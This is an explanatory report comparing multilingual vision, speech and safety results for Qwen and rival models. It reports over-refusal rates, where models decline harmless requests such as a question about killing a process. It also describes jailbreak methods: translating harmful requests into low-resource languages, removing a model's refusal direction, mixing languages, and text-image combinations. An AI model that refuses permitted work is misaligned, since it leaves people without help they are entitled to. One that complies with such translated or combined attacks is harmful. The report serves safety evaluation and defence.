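This table shows accuracy in percent. The last two columns are averages over the 23 languages other than English.

| Model | All in English | All in another language | English question, picture in another language |
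|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 86.7 | 82.6 | 82.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 83.6 | 80.3 | 79.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.8 | 80.3 | 81.3 |
| MiniMax M3 | 77.3 | 64.4 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 74.2 | 67.2 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 67.2 | 64.0 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.1 | 54.9 | 50.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 59.4 | 54.1 | 52.9 |

Qwen3.5 loses only 3 points when everything is in another language, but 13 when only the picture is. It can evidently read most of these charts, but has more trouble connecting an English question to labels in another language. Having to translate the answer explains only part of such losses, since MiniMax M3 loses 11 points even on answers that need no translation, such as numbers. *Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty et al., 2026) found a similar weakness in models, which linked objects to their attributes fairly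 well across closely related languages but much worse across scripts and language families.

A multimodal model can perform worse in some languages because of how it processes the text, even when it processes the image in the same way. In *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual*, de Curtò, Liz and de Zarzà (2026) used the same vision encoder for 13 languages and changed only the text. The model was worse at finding the right part of an image from Arabic, Basque and Luxembourgish words than from words in larger languages, and a vision encoder seven times the size did not close the gap. CLIP only matches images with text, so this is indirect evidence about Qwen.

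The Qwen scores in the table look too low. Alibaba reports 83.7 for Qwen3.8-27B on CharXiv, an English test that supplied some of the charts. Jiang and colleagues limited answers to 10,240 tokens, which may have cut off long reasoning. It is therefore safer to compare one model's scores across languages than to compare Qwen with its rivals.

Averages also hide low scores in individual languages. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both average 80.4 when the picture and question match, but in Telugu Kimi scores 64.1 and Gemini 77.3. Telugu was the worst language for most models. Flaws in the test may explain some of the low Telugu scores, because both reviewers were native Chinese speakers who relied on translation tools for languages other than Chinese and English.

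Models have improved a great deal since *xGQA* (2021), in which models trained for the task only in English scored more than 38 points lower on average when questions about images were translated. Some of the remaining difficulty comes from script. *POLYCHARTQA* (2025), a test with 22,606 charts in ten languages, found that models performed worst in non-Latin scripts.

### How much comes from misreading

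Gao, Song and colleagues (2025) measured reading errors directly in *Benchmarking and Boosting Multilingual Capabilities of LVLMs via OCR-Centric Reinforcement Learning*. They put 1,730 college-level questions into ten languages and presented the text either separately from the picture or printed inside it. They also gave some models the printed version with the correct text added.

| Model | Text separate | Text in image | Text in image, correct text added |
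|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.2 | 78.5 | 80.5 |
| GPT-5 | 72.9 | 69.0 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, thinking | 65.0 | 61.5 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, thinking | 38.6 | 34.9 | 41.8 |

For both Qwen models, the added text more than made up for the loss, so misreading can explain the whole loss. The text also made the smaller model's scores much more even across languages, reducing their standard deviation from 22% of the average to about 4%.

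Arabic and Thai were the hardest to read. In a separate test where the print shrank line by line, Qwen3-VL-235B in non-thinking mode made its first mistake at an average font size of about 22 across the ten languages, and Gemini at about 10. Qwen3-VL-8B usually failed near the first line, at about size 38.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-VL-8B to read computer-generated lines of text. Its score rose by 6 points when the text was in the image, which they take as further proof that reading was the bottleneck. But its score rose by 8 points when the text was given separately, which better reading is unlikely to explain. The same training improved a 32-billion-parameter model's reading but slightly lowered its scores on questions about images.

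### Documents in five languages

Real documents also have columns, footnotes and multiple pages. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues, 2026) tests 45 open-weight models and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23,146 examples in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The documents are PDFs from the web, and more than half are about law, the economy, politics, medicine or education. About 13% of the examples have two to five pages.

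The 13 tasks range from copying out the text to translating it. Each has its own metric, and the headline figure is their plain average. For copying, the score is

1 − min(1, edits / characters in the correct text)

where edits is the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to correct the model's version. Reading the German word "Straße" as "Strabe" takes one edit in six characters and scores 0.83. The table multiplies all scores by 100.

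| Model | Average | Copying text | Locating parts of a page | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69.0 | 80.6 | 61.1 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.1 | 76.8 | 61.6 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.8 | 82.2 | 52.1 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.3 | 76.8 | 38.6 | 67.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65.8 | 73.8 | 44.5 | 71.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65.4 | 73.2 | 52.7 | 66.2 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 62.1 | 76.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
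| GLM-4.5V | 59.2 | 76.8 | 44.0 | 63.4 |
| Kimi-VL-16B | 46.8 | 60.4 | 5.0 | 36.7 |

Qwen is among the best open models for documents, but its lead on this test doesn't establish that it is ahead of the others, because Qwen3.5-122B wrote most of the questions and reference answers. Human reviewers accepted at least 90% of the references in every task where they judged them, but a good answer can still differ from the reference in wording or layout. Gabburo and colleagues estimate that Qwen models score 7.8 points higher than other models of the same size. The advantage averages 8.7 points on tasks scored by similarity to a reference and 2.7 on the other two, which are locating parts of a page and writing summaries that meet a set condition. The average scores on those two tasks are 71.9 for Qwen3.5-27B, 71.1 for Gemma 4, 70.8 for InternVL3.5 and 69.9 for Qwen3.6-27B.

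English was the strongest language for 34 of the 45 open models, and German was the weakest for 42. Average scores were 55.7 in English, 53.8 in Spanish, 53.3 in Italian, 52.5 in French and 50.6 in German. Larger models had about the same gap of roughly five points between their best and worst languages. Differences in subject matter do not explain the gap, although law made up 36% of the Italian examples and only 5% of the English ones. The cause of the German result is unknown. All five languages use the Latin alphabet and have plenty of text online, so Thai or Arabic documents could be much harder.

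Spreading a document over several pages lowered scores by 15.3 points for copying text and 12.1 for translation, more than changing its language did. A model can also read text well without giving a useful answer. The small text-reading model dots.ocr scored 75.6 for copying but 0.3 for extracting names, because it produced its usual full-page output whatever the instruction was.

### What translated image data adds

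*Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (Baiamonte, Fano and colleagues, 2026) describes training data made in the same five languages from PixMo, an English collection of images with captions and questions. Qwen3-VL-235B translated the questions without the images, but rewrote the answers and captions with the image as input. The model could therefore correct some mistakes in the originals, such as the wrong company name on a worker's shirt, but it also introduced new ones. About 40% of its answers to counting questions were wrong, and annotators corrected them by hand. In samples of the captions, annotators accepted the content of 97% in Spanish but only 79% in French, though the language was nearly always good.

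The researchers built small vision-language models around three existing language models and trained them on either English data or data in all five languages. The table shows how much the multilingual data changed the models' average scores in the four non-English languages.

| Test | Llama 3 3B | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (general questions) | +1.5 | +0.7 | +1.0 |
| AI2D (diagrams) | +2.0 | 0 | +6.3 |
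| POPE (is an object in the picture?) | +1.4 | −1.3 | 0 |

Qwen3-4B gained almost nothing from multilingual training here, although Baiamonte and colleagues call such training consistently beneficial. Qwen3 was already strong in these languages from its text training, which may have left less room for improvement. The English-only models were trained on the original PixMo text, so some of the Llama gains may come from rewriting that text rather than from adding languages.

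Multilingual data mattered more once the researchers added questions about charts to the training. With English charts only, Llama 3 3B's POPE scores in German, French and Italian fell from around 80 to exactly 66.7. POPE has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, and its score combines precision (the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of true "yes" cases it finds). A model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so it scores

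2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.667

The model had almost certainly stopped using the picture in those languages. Multilingual chart data brought its average back up to 80.4.

### Local pictures and blind guesses

Translated tests keep the original pictures, so they rarely show whether a model recognises a Thai breakfast dish or an Ethiopian festival. *CVQA* (Romero, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) contains about 10,000 image questions in 31 languages, representing the cultures of 30 countries. ALM-bench also tests cultural content and covers 100 languages. *Kaleidoscope* (2025) uses questions with images from real exams in 18 countries, including exams in mathematics, medicine and driving.

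Asking these questions in both the local language and English helps to separate missing knowledge from weak language skills. If a model can name a dish in English but not in Thai, it recognises the dish but its Thai is too weak to name it. If it fails in both, it probably does not know the dish.

Alibaba has not reported this for its recent omni models. Neither the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* nor *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) includes any of the three among its benchmarks. The vision tests in *Qwen3.8-Omni* concentrate on agents, video, mathematics and charts.

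Models can also guess answers from the question alone. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) tests this by giving six small open models, including Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B, the questions without the images. Suppose a model gets 60% of four-option questions right with the picture and 45% without it. It beats chance by 35 points, but the picture contributes only 15 of them. A model that knows more facts in English will guess better in English, so evaluators should repeat this check in every language before attributing a gap between languages to vision.

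### Counting errors in speech

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate:

(wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the correct transcript

Word error rate depends on where words begin and end, which Thai does not mark with spaces. If a model transcribes the spoken phrase ห้ามจอด ("no parking") without its tone mark, it gets one of seven characters wrong. The word error rate is 50% if the scoring software treats the phrase as two words and 100% if it treats it as one. Even in German, which puts spaces between words, transcribing "Parkverbot" as "Park Verbot" counts as one wrong word and one extra word, an error rate of 200% for a harmless mistake.

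The character error rate avoids the problem by counting characters, and is 14% for the Thai example. But it is usually lower than the word error rate. *OmniTag-LLM* (2026) reports a word error rate of 8.6% and a character error rate of 5.1% for Qwen3-Omni on English recordings. Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) uses character errors for Chinese and word errors for English, so a lower Chinese figure does not prove that the model transcribes Chinese better.

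### Qwen against its rivals

Alibaba's broadest speech test is FLEURS, a set of recorded sentences in many languages. The table shows the two omni reports' average error rates over 60 languages; lower is better.

| Model | Qwen3.5-Omni report | Qwen3.8-Omni report |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 6.55 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash | 10.75 | – |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | – | 9.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.32 | – |
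| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 7.9 |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 | – | 23.6 |
| ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite | – | 32.1 |

Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus has a small lead over Gemini in both reports. But its error rate differs by 0.65 points between the two reports, almost as much as its lead in either, so small changes in the test or scoring could reverse the order. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash improves on the earlier Flash model but does worse than both the earlier Plus model and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

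Alibaba gives more detail by language for Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR, a model that only transcribes speech. Its average error rate on nine FLEURS languages is 3.85%, compared with 3.25% for Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2. Qwen is best in Indonesian, Japanese and Korean, while Microsoft is best in Thai, Filipino, Vietnamese and Malay. In Spanish and Portuguese, Alibaba's previous model beats both. On Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, Qwen has the lowest error rate in Thai, so a developer can't pick the best Thai system from one test. On GigaSpeechBench, Qwen leads in all seven East and Southeast Asian languages, but its average error rate is 15.09%, so the low FLEURS figures are a poor guide to accuracy on harder recordings.

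Qwen's largest advantage is in varieties of Chinese. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus has an error rate of 1.95% in Cantonese on Common Voice, compared with 13.40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On KeSpeech, a set of Mandarin dialect recordings, the figures are 3.46% and 23.67%. Both datasets have been public for years and include training recordings, so Qwen's training data may include similar material, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

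Smaller models still struggle with dialects. Alibaba gave Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash 12 hours to improve how well Qwen2.5-Omni-3B recognizes the Sichuan dialect. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash made 3,413 training examples and cut the character error rate from 25.79% to 15.30%. It used the same test set to decide which changes to keep, so the improvement on new speakers may be smaller.

Accents get even less attention. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus's English Common Voice result, 4.83%, is a single average, so it cannot show whether the model recognizes speech from a Lagos speaker as well as from a London one.

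### Languages claimed and languages scored

Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash has the same list of supported languages as its predecessor, including 74 languages and 39 Chinese dialects for speech input. The FLEURS average covers 60 languages, so it leaves out at least 14 of the 74. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* does not name Telugu, Kazakh, Lingala or Maori among the languages in its FLEURS tests, although all four are on the supported list. It does name Gujarati, which is not on that list.

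The main results include no separate score for most of the 60 languages. Of the 39 dialects, only Cantonese and Taiwanese Mandarin have their own scores there, alongside a combined KeSpeech score. A hospital in Wenzhou, whose dialect is on the list, would have to record its own patients to find out whether the model recognizes their speech.

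## How the models handle harmful requests across languages and media

The results of a safety test depend heavily on how evaluators count the answers, especially in languages the model knows badly.

### What the rates measure

The unsafe-answer rate, which many researchers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The refusal rate is the share of requests the model declines. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. Some answers are neither helpful nor refusals, because they are gibberish or irrelevant.

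The invented figures below describe a model that received 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each of three languages. The model is highly proficient in English, fairly proficient in Thai and barely proficient in a third language, X.

| Requests and answers | English | Thai | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: refusal | 95 | 84 | 20 |
| Harmful: harmful answer | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Harmful: incoherent answer | 0 | 2 | 74 |
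| Harmless: useful answer | 96 | 91 | 22 |
| Harmless: refusal | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Harmless: incoherent answer | 0 | 3 | 75 |

The model's poor command of X makes its safety results in that language misleading. It gives useful answers to only 22 out of 100 harmless requests, and only 26 of its answers to harmful requests are coherent. Six of those 26, or 23%, are harmful. Its overall unsafe-answer rate in X is 6%, almost as low as in English, and it has the lowest over-refusal in X. If a later version learned X properly and the same proportion of its coherent answers were harmful, its unsafe-answer rate would rise to 23%.

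Counting every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful causes the opposite error and would give X a rate of 80%. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), a study of Google's Gemma models, found that this method overstated harm by a factor of 2 to 3 when the attacks had been developed on the model being tested, and by a factor of 6 to 16 when they had been developed on another model.

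In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), safety institutes and government offices from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada tested two open models in ten languages. An answer counted as acceptable only if it was both safe and relevant, and human annotators checked a judge model's verdicts. The models produced gibberish more often in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. In several languages, including Mandarin, some answers opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. Refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to be indirect, so software that looks for phrases such as "I can't" could miss them.

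Mistral Large and Gemma 2 stayed within about 10–15% of their English results in every language. Neither is from a Chinese lab, so the exercise is more useful as a guide to testing than as evidence about Qwen.

### From 2023 to the current models

In 2023, several groups found that translating a harmful request was often enough to get an answer. *All Languages Matter* (2023) introduced XSafety, a ten-language benchmark presented as the first of its kind. Deng, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba's DAMO Academy and Nanyang Technological University built another, MultiJail, described in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2024). The best-known result came from Yong, Menghini and Bach, who got harmful answers from GPT-4 to 79% of their requests by translating them into low-resource languages. They counted a request as successful if it worked in any of several languages,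 so the rate for a single language was lower.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) compares the 79% figure with a small test of Llama 3.1 8B. The model gave unsafe answers to none of 75 harmful requests in English and to 35 of 375 (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The models, judges and counting rules differ too much for the two results to measure progress, but the newer test suggests that a gap between English and other languages remains in at least some models.

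For a recent Qwen model, the gap has almost disappeared on direct requests. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested Qwen3.5-27B in 60 languages with requests based on 200 from HarmBench, an English safety benchmark. They built the test in four steps:

1. A language model replaced the harmful words in each request with labelled blanks.
2. It translated the sentence around the blanks, which is easier than translating the full request because models often refuse to translate harmful text.
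3. It filled the blanks with harmful terms in the target language. Some versions used local references, such as an extremist group from the region.
4. It also filled them with harmless terms, to produce a similar request that the model should answer.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B judged the answers. The table shows the results in percent. The last column comes from a second set of requests, in 44 languages.

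| Model | Unsafe, original English | Unsafe, translated | Unsafe, local references | Over-refusal | Over-refusal, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 17.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 | 45.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 | 12.8 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.6 | 6.1 |

Olmo was perfect in English but gave unsafe answers to nearly one in seven translated requests, which shows why testing only in English is not enough. Qwen3.5 almost never gave unsafe answers in any version of the test. It refused few harmless requests in the main set but 17% in the second, and 31% when they were written with the elaborate framing people use to get around safeguards. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, because safety experts who checked a sample in 11 languages agreed with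 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones.

The main weakness of these results is that incoherent answers count neither as unsafe responses to harmful requests nor as refusals of harmless ones. A model that answered every Quechua request with gibberish would therefore get a perfect score in that language. Qwen3.5 is too capable in most large languages for this to explain its overall result, but it could make the average in the smallest ones look better than it should. The requests were also single messages, so the results don't cover repeated attempts to get a model to comply over a long conversation.

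### Other tests of Chinese models

Other benchmarks give less reassuring results for older Chinese models. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) put 670 prompts to each model in each of four languages and had GPT-5.4-mini score the answers from 0 to 1, with 1 the safest. It reports an English average and an average over all four languages. Because English makes up a quarter of the second figure, the average for the other three languages is

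(4 × average over all languages − English average) / 3

| Model | English | Other three languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.49 |

Qwen and Kimi are less safe in other languages than in English. The two DeepSeek models are slightly safer outside English, but their safeguards in English are weak, and weaker than those of Qwen and Kimi. All four models trail the safest models by much more than their own safety varies between languages.

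*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used 45,000 items in 12 languages, including both translations and text originally written in those languages. In samples of ordinary machine translations, 71% of the Bengali items and 36% of the Malay ones contained errors. Automatic correction and human review cut these rates to 12% and 3%.

The vulnerability score is the average of a model's rate of unsafe answers and its error rate on a multiple-choice test of recognising harmful content. Lower scores are better. DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored 26.6 in English, averaged 30.6 across languages and did worst in Serbian. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 24.4 and did worse in English (27.6) than in Bengali (23.4) or Malay (21.6).

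Whether Qwen2.5-7B appears less safe in Thai than in Russian depends on the test. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), it complied with 21.0% of harmful requests in Thai and 9.6% in Russian. In *LinguaSafe*, the same model did best in Thai and worst in Russian. Wang and colleagues translated English requests and measured compliance, while *LinguaSafe* also included native material and tested recognition as well as compliance.

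In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested ten models on 6,000 prompts about subjects such as caste, religion and health in 12 South Asian languages. Safety verdicts agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. This figure may make the models look less consistent than they are. If agreement means the same verdict in all 12 languages, a model that independently gives its usual verdict 84% of the time in each language would produce about the same figure, since 0.84¹² is about 0.12.

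### Why refusals transfer only in part

A model learns to refuse harmful requests from examples and rewards, mostly in a few widely used languages. This training changes how it responds to certain patterns in its internal vectors. A refusal learned in English also works in Thai if the Thai request produces nearly the same pattern as its English translation, but is less reliable if the patterns are only loosely similar.

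Researchers disagree about the main cause of the failures. Some think developers provide too little safety training in most languages. Others think the model understands the language well enough to answer a request but not well enough to recognise the harm in it.

Wang and colleagues looked inside the models for a signal that controls refusal. They averaged a model's vectors for harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference:

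refusal direction = average harmful vector − average harmless vector

Removing the refusal direction found in English from the models' calculations made them comply far more often with 572 harmful requests in all 14 languages tested. Directions found in German, Chinese or Thai worked just as well, and compliance in most languages approached or exceeded 90%. A model evidently does not learn a separate refusal mechanism for each language, so damage to the mechanism in one language can spread to all of them.

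The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B complied before any change to the model.

| Language | Compliance, % |
|---|---|
| Spanish | 8.7 |
| English, Italian, Russian | 9.6 |
| French, Polish | 12.4 |
| German | 13.5 |
| Chinese | 14.9 |
| Dutch | 16.1 |
| Arabic | 16.3 |
| Thai | 21.0 |
| Japanese | 22.2 |
| Korean | 23.4 |
| Yoruba | 74.0 |

Although Qwen is a Chinese model, it complied with harmful requests more often in Chinese than in English. The requests were translated from English, which may have favoured English. The Yoruba figure probably overstates harm, because the judge sorted answers into refusals and compliance and may have counted confused answers as compliance.

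If the refusal direction is shared, something else must explain the failures. Wang and colleagues found that the vectors for harmful and harmless requests lie closer together outside English, so a harmful request triggers a weaker signal. This supports the explanation based on weak understanding. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) studies the same Qwen model in six languages, including Amharic, Burmese and Yoruba, and argues instead that the model represents the harm but fails to act on it. The two findings may be compatible, since the vectors for harmful and harmless requests could be distinguishable but still too close together for a harmful request to trigger a refusal.

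Training experiments provide the best evidence that more safety data helps. Neuwinger and colleagues trained several models on refusals and useful answers in 44 languages, which cut the rate of unsafe answers from 15.9% to 1.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 21.5% to 4.3% for Olmo 3 7B. Safety improved almost as much in languages left out of the training, so the models must already have been capable enough in those languages for the training to carry over.

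This training raised Llama's over-refusal rate from 4.5% to 14.1%, though a further round of preference training brought it back to 5.3%. Llama's score on school mathematics fell from 84.0 to 67.9 and barely recovered. The experiments did not include Qwen. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* proposes adding a term to ordinary safety training in one language. The term makes a model's internal vectors for different languages more alike, so developers don't need a full set of safety examples in each language.

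Both explanations are probably right, for different languages. A model that handles Thai well but was trained on few Thai refusals can be improved with safety data in Thai or a related language. A model that handles Yoruba poorly may need more Yoruba text as well. At intermediate levels of proficiency, a model may be able to give useful answers to harmful requests before it can reliably recognise them as harmful, so developers who improve a model's ability in a language should retest its safety in that language, even if earlier results were good.

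Developers who adapt a finished model can weaken its refusals even when they train it on harmless data. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* describes training Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 on such data in nine languages. Compliance with harmful requests rose as much as fourfold in some settings, and the effect depended on both the training language and the test language. Mixing languages within one request can also weaken refusals, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

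### When a harmless sentence meets a harmless picture

A harmless sentence and a harmless photograph can together make a harmful request. "How can I take this without anyone noticing?" is a joke when sent with a photograph of a birthday cake in an office kitchen, but a request for help with theft when the photograph shows an open handbag beside a sleeping train passenger. A filter that checks the text and image separately finds nothing wrong, so the model has to work out what "this" refers to and what the user wants to do with it. *USB*, by Zheng, Chen and colleagues, presents a benchmark built around such combinations, with 61 categories of risk and four ways of combining text and images.

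Safety training on text may not prepare a model for harmful requests in images. A model may have learned to refuse a typed request for instructions to make a weapon, but a picture of the same words reaches it as vectors from the vision encoder, not as tokens from its vocabulary. The model will refuse the request in the picture only if training has taught it to treat the two forms alike.

*Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) contains 100,440 harmful pairs of images and text in ten languages: English, Chinese, Arabic, French, German, Japanese, Norwegian, Finnish, Russian and Spanish. In about half of the pairs, the text contains the harmful request and the picture is harmless. In the rest, most of the harm is in the picture, which may show a scene, printed words or both. The researchers did not test pairs in which the picture and the text are each harmless alone.

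GPT-5 judged the answers and agreed with human reviewers 93% of the time. The table gives unsafe-answer rates in percent. The first three Qwen rows are averages over small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Harm in text: English, Chinese | Harm in text: other eight | Harm in picture: English, Chinese | Harm in picture: other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 67.8 | 70.3 | 43.6 | 35.9 |
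| Qwen2.5-VL | 49.7 | 56.6 | 37.8 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 23.8 | 35.7 | 26.4 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 14.3 | 34.7 | 25.3 | 22.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 49.2 | 50.5 | 33.3 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 28.1 | 24.7 | 22.6 |

Qwen became much safer with each generation, but it improved more in English and Chinese than in the other eight languages. When the harm was in the text, the gap between the two groups grew from 2.5 points to 11.9. Qwen3-VL-32B also did much better than the smaller Qwen3-VL models in English and Chinese, but only one point better in the other languages. Those include French, German and Spanish, which have a lot of text online, so weak understanding is an unlikely explanation. Too little safety training in those languages is a more likely one.

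A model can appear safe on harmful pictures because it misunderstands them. Most of the models gave fewer unsafe answers to these pictures in languages other than English and Chinese. In one case, a model read a harmful English phrase in a picture and gave an unsafe answer, but it misread the Arabic version and wrote about something else, which counted as safe. Between Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, the rate of unsafe answers to pictures fell in English and Chinese but rose slightly in the other languages. The newer model may read those languages better and so answer harmful requests that the older one misunderstood.

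Pictures that combined a scene with printed words led to unsafe answers most often. The smaller Qwen3-VL models answered them unsafely 35.6% of the time, compared with 31.5% for printed words alone and 20.4% for scenes alone. Over-refusal was low, at about 1.5% in each group of languages.

Simple instructions reduced unsafe answers but did not eliminate them. *All Languages Matter* had reported good results from telling ChatGPT to think in English before answering in the user's language, but when Shi and colleagues tried this on vision models, it helped only slightly. Asking Gemini 3 to check its own answers lowered its rate of unsafe answers outside English and Chinese from 25.3% to 19.7%.

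### Speech and video

There is much less evidence for speech. *OutSafe-Bench* (2025) scores the risk in models' responses to images, audio and video, with higher scores meaning more risk. Gemini 2.0 scored 0.87 on images, 1.33 on audio and 2.09 on video. For property and privacy, it scored 0.57 on images but 3.18 on audio, so a good result in one medium does not reliably predict a good result in another. The benchmark includes one Chinese model, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-pro, which scored 0.68 on images, slightly better than GPT-4o's 0.75. These figures do not show how Qwen's omni models respond to harmful spoken requests, in Chinese or any other language.

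Qwen3.5-Omni's training could help it refuse harmful spoken requests, because the Qwen team taught it to answer spoken questions as it answered the same questions in writing. If the training included harmful requests, the model's written refusals would have served as examples for how to respond to speech. The effect would still be weakest in languages where the model often mishears the speaker. A service could instead transcribe the recording and check the text, but a transcript loses the speaker's tone, and a recognition error could remove the word that made the request harmful.

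### Qwen3Guard

A guard model is a separate classifier that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe. A service can use it to block a request before it reaches the main model, or an answer before it reaches the user. Alibaba released Qwen3Guard with open weights in September 2025, in versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the model covers violence, other crimes, sexual content, personal data, self-harm, unethical acts, copyright and political subjects, as well as attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

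The Qwen team trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million examples. Chinese made up 26.6% of them, English 21.9% and Korean 9.9%. Ten more languages, from Indonesian to Thai, made up between 2.5% and 5.4% each, and all the others together made up 5.6%, or about 67,000 examples. Much of the multilingual data came from machine translation into 15 languages. Alibaba claims support for 119 languages and dialects, so for most of them Qwen3Guard depends on the language ability of the underlying Qwen3 model.

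Besides "safe" and "unsafe", Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label for content that some services would allow and others wouldn't. To create it, the team split the training data in half. They trained a strict classifier and a lenient one on each half by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples, then ran both on the other half. They labelled an example controversial when the two classifiers disagreed. The label therefore marks cases that are borderline for the classifiers, not necessarily cases where, say, Indonesian and German users would disagree about what is acceptable.

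A service can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). This choice matters much more outside English. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's results on RTP-LX, a test of toxic prompts. The F1 score combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts the model flags.

| Language | Share of training data, % | F1, strict | F1, loose |
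|---|---|---|---|
| English | 21.9 | 92.1 | 74.8 |
| Chinese | 26.6 | 90.6 | 62.4 |
| Korean | 9.9 | 86.2 | 54.9 |
| Indonesian | 5.4 | 75.3 | 54.9 |
| Japanese | 4.8 | 91.3 | 53.9 |
| Arabic | 4.7 | 88.4 | 43.5 |
| Spanish | 2.7 | 88.9 | 77.4 |
| 30 others, average | – | 83.9 | 43.9 |

Strict mode scores 8 points lower in the 30 other languages than in English, while loose mode scores 31 points lower. A company that chooses loose mode after testing it in English may get a filter that barely works in Arabic. The amount of training data doesn't predict the score well, since Spanish has half as much as Indonesian but scores far higher.

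RTP-LX covers 40 languages, but the test of answers covers only 17. On the second test, the same model scores lower in English, at 78.9, but does almost as well in other languages, averaging 77.3 in the eight that the Qwen team does not list separately. Roughly 80 of the 119 languages have no published score on either test.

The team's headline averages are also somewhat inflated, because they use whichever mode did better on each benchmark. For English prompts, this gives an average of 90.0, but either mode alone averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, an earlier guard model.

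### Checking an answer as it appears

The standard version of Qwen3Guard checks an answer once it is complete. A second version, Qwen3Guard-Stream, checks each token as the main model generates it, so a service can stop an answer partway through. It flags an answer only when it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial, to avoid false alarms from a single odd token.

To train this version, the team had to find the point at which each harmful answer became harmful:

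1. They cut the answer off after each token and had several language models continue it.
2. The standard Qwen3Guard judged the continuations. If at least 85% were unsafe or controversial, the token became a candidate.
3. Qwen3-235B-A22B then judged the text up to that token, without guessing what would follow.
4. The first token that met both conditions marked the start of the harmful part.

In about 86% of 813 test answers, Qwen3Guard-Stream raised its first flag in the sentence that human annotators had chosen. It had more difficulty when the text included a model's chain of reasoning, catching the problem within 128 tokens in about two thirds of cases.

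Checking token by token usually lowers F1 by about two points, but the drop can be larger outside English. For the 8-billion-parameter model in strict mode, the RTP-LX score rose slightly in English but fell from 90.6 to 80.0 in Chinese and from 91.3 to 83.9 in Japanese. The smallest model's score fell from 72.2 to 61.5 in the 30 other languages.

### Using the guard to train a model

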